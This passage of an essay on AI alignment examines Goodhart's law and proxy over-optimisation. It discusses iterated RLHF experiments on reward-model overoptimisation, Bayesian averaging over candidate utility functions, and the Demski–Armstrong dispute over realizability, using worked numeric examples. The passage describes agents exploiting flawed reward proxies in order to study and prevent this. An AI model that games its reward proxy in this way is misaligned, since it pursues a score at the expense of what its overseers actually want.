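For example, people agree that reading a neighbor's private letters violates their privacy. Developers could hold debates about a slightly less familiar case, such as an employer reading staff email, and then about a shop that infers a customer's pregnancy from her purchases. Much later, they might reach a system that infers people's thoughts from how they move. In each debate, one side would argue that the new case is like the settled ones, and the other that it is different. People would make a ruling, check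 it by reflecting longer or consulting a larger group, and only then use it to revise the proxy and widen the base distribution.

Mistakes accumulate when each extension relies on the one before. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 in a row are right is only 36%. Small steps make each ruling easier, but they can lead people to a conclusion they would have rejected at the start. It may then be hard to tell whether they have learned something or been misled.

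Armstrong's default conflicts with this plan because enlarging the region means approaching the situations he would penalize. The conflict is milder if people only discuss those situations. They can debate whether to create willing slaves without creating any, and if the debate settles the question, the reason for the penalty disappears. But people may not know what they think of a new technology until they've lived with it, and a strange debate can mislead its judge even if nobody acts on the result.

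Experiments that repeatedly retrain a reward model on fresh feedback provide some indirect evidence about enlarging the region where the proxy is valid. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this kind of retraining on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback. They varied how training data carried over between rounds, which reward function they optimized and which version of the language model each round started from. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But with some choices of starting model, training often failed to recover from overoptimization in an early round.

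These results are encouraging and suggest that developers should keep an early version of the model to return to. But the benchmark has a fixed set of true preferences, so every round has a reliable source of corrections. When people extend a concept to a new kind of case, the only corrections come from their own judgements, which may be wrong or not yet settled.

### Keeping track of uncertainty instead

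Some researchers doubt that a system needs an explicit border. They think it should assign probabilities to possible versions of V and maximize the average, which would make it cautious wherever those versions disagree badly enough.

In the example of the thousand plans, suppose an agent gives probability p to the hypothesis that every plan with a score above 100 is worth −1,000, and otherwise trusts U. A strange plan then has an expected value of 120(1 − p) − 1,000p. If p exceeds about 1.8%, this is below 100, so the agent prefers the best ordinary plan. At p = 5%, a strange plan has an expected value of 64. But if the agent can ask whether the hypothesis is true by giving up 5 points, asking has an expected value of 0.95 × 120 + 0.05 × 100 − 5 = 114, so it will ask, even though nobody programmed it to do so at a particular border.

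*All I know is Goodhart* argues that even very general knowledge can help. An agent that knows that the strong reading of Goodhart's law holds can rule out every version of V under which maximizing U would be at least as good as the default policy. The average of the remaining versions differs from U, so the agent doesn't simply maximize U. This restriction is stronger for more powerful agents, because they can push U higher.

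A commenter objected that the agent could switch to a very different policy that also scores extremely well on U. The agent has learned that one policy is bad, which need not imply anything about another. To learn about other policies from this one, it would need to know how errors under different policies are related, much as Plaut and colleagues' agent relies on what similar situations have in common.

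Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* objects more broadly that an average of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy, so strong optimization may make it fail too. Suppose an agent assigns 40% probability to the true utility function and 60% to a wrong one. A compromise plan worth 50 under both averages 50. A plan worth 100 under the wrong function and 0 under the true one averages 60, so the agent chooses it. Demski argues that the true utility function needs a probability above one half to be guaranteed any influence in the worst case. He expects better results in practice because plausible hypotheses will often agree.

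Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes the true utility is roughly proportional to resources. If the true utility instead falls steeply when something essential is lost, it can influence the agent's choice far out of proportion to its probability. If the second plan were worth −1,000 under the true utility, its average value would be −340, and the agent would choose the compromise.

The disagreement depends mostly on *realizability*, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If p is zero in the example of the thousand plans, the agent picks a strange plan. Demski considers realizability unrealistic because an agent is a small part of the world and can't represent all of it. He also doubts that people have a true utility function for the hypotheses to include. He puts more weight on *calibration*, which requires an agent to correct its estimates if they have been systematically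 too high or too low. But calibration doesn't help with extreme cases that the agent has rarely encountered.

Armstrong agrees that his approach needs realizability. He defines the desired utility as the one that a process constructs from observations of people and assumptions about how to interpret them. The right utility is then among the hypotheses by definition, if the set is large enough. This answers the objection formally, but people still need a reason to believe that the process will produce something they want.

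In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong also defends averaging against a more cautious rule, which maximizes the lowest value that any hypothesis gives. He argues that the agent can include any good reason for caution in the average and weigh it against other considerations. The cautious rule can give up unlimited value for a tiny improvement under the worst hypothesis. A commenter replied that worst-case reasoning is appropriate when an opponent chooses where the dangers are, and Taylor justified quantilization in the same way.

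Armstrong concedes that averaging fails if every hypothesis omits something important. If an AI system's target depends only on world GDP and human survival, no weighting of the two will make it take happiness into account.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can consider every computable world-model, which makes it safe to assume that the true model is among them (realizability), but nobody could run such an agent. A practical system has to use far fewer hypotheses and, like an ensemble of reward models, will be overconfident wherever those hypotheses share a mistake. It needs a separate warning to detect those cases, such as distance from the training data.
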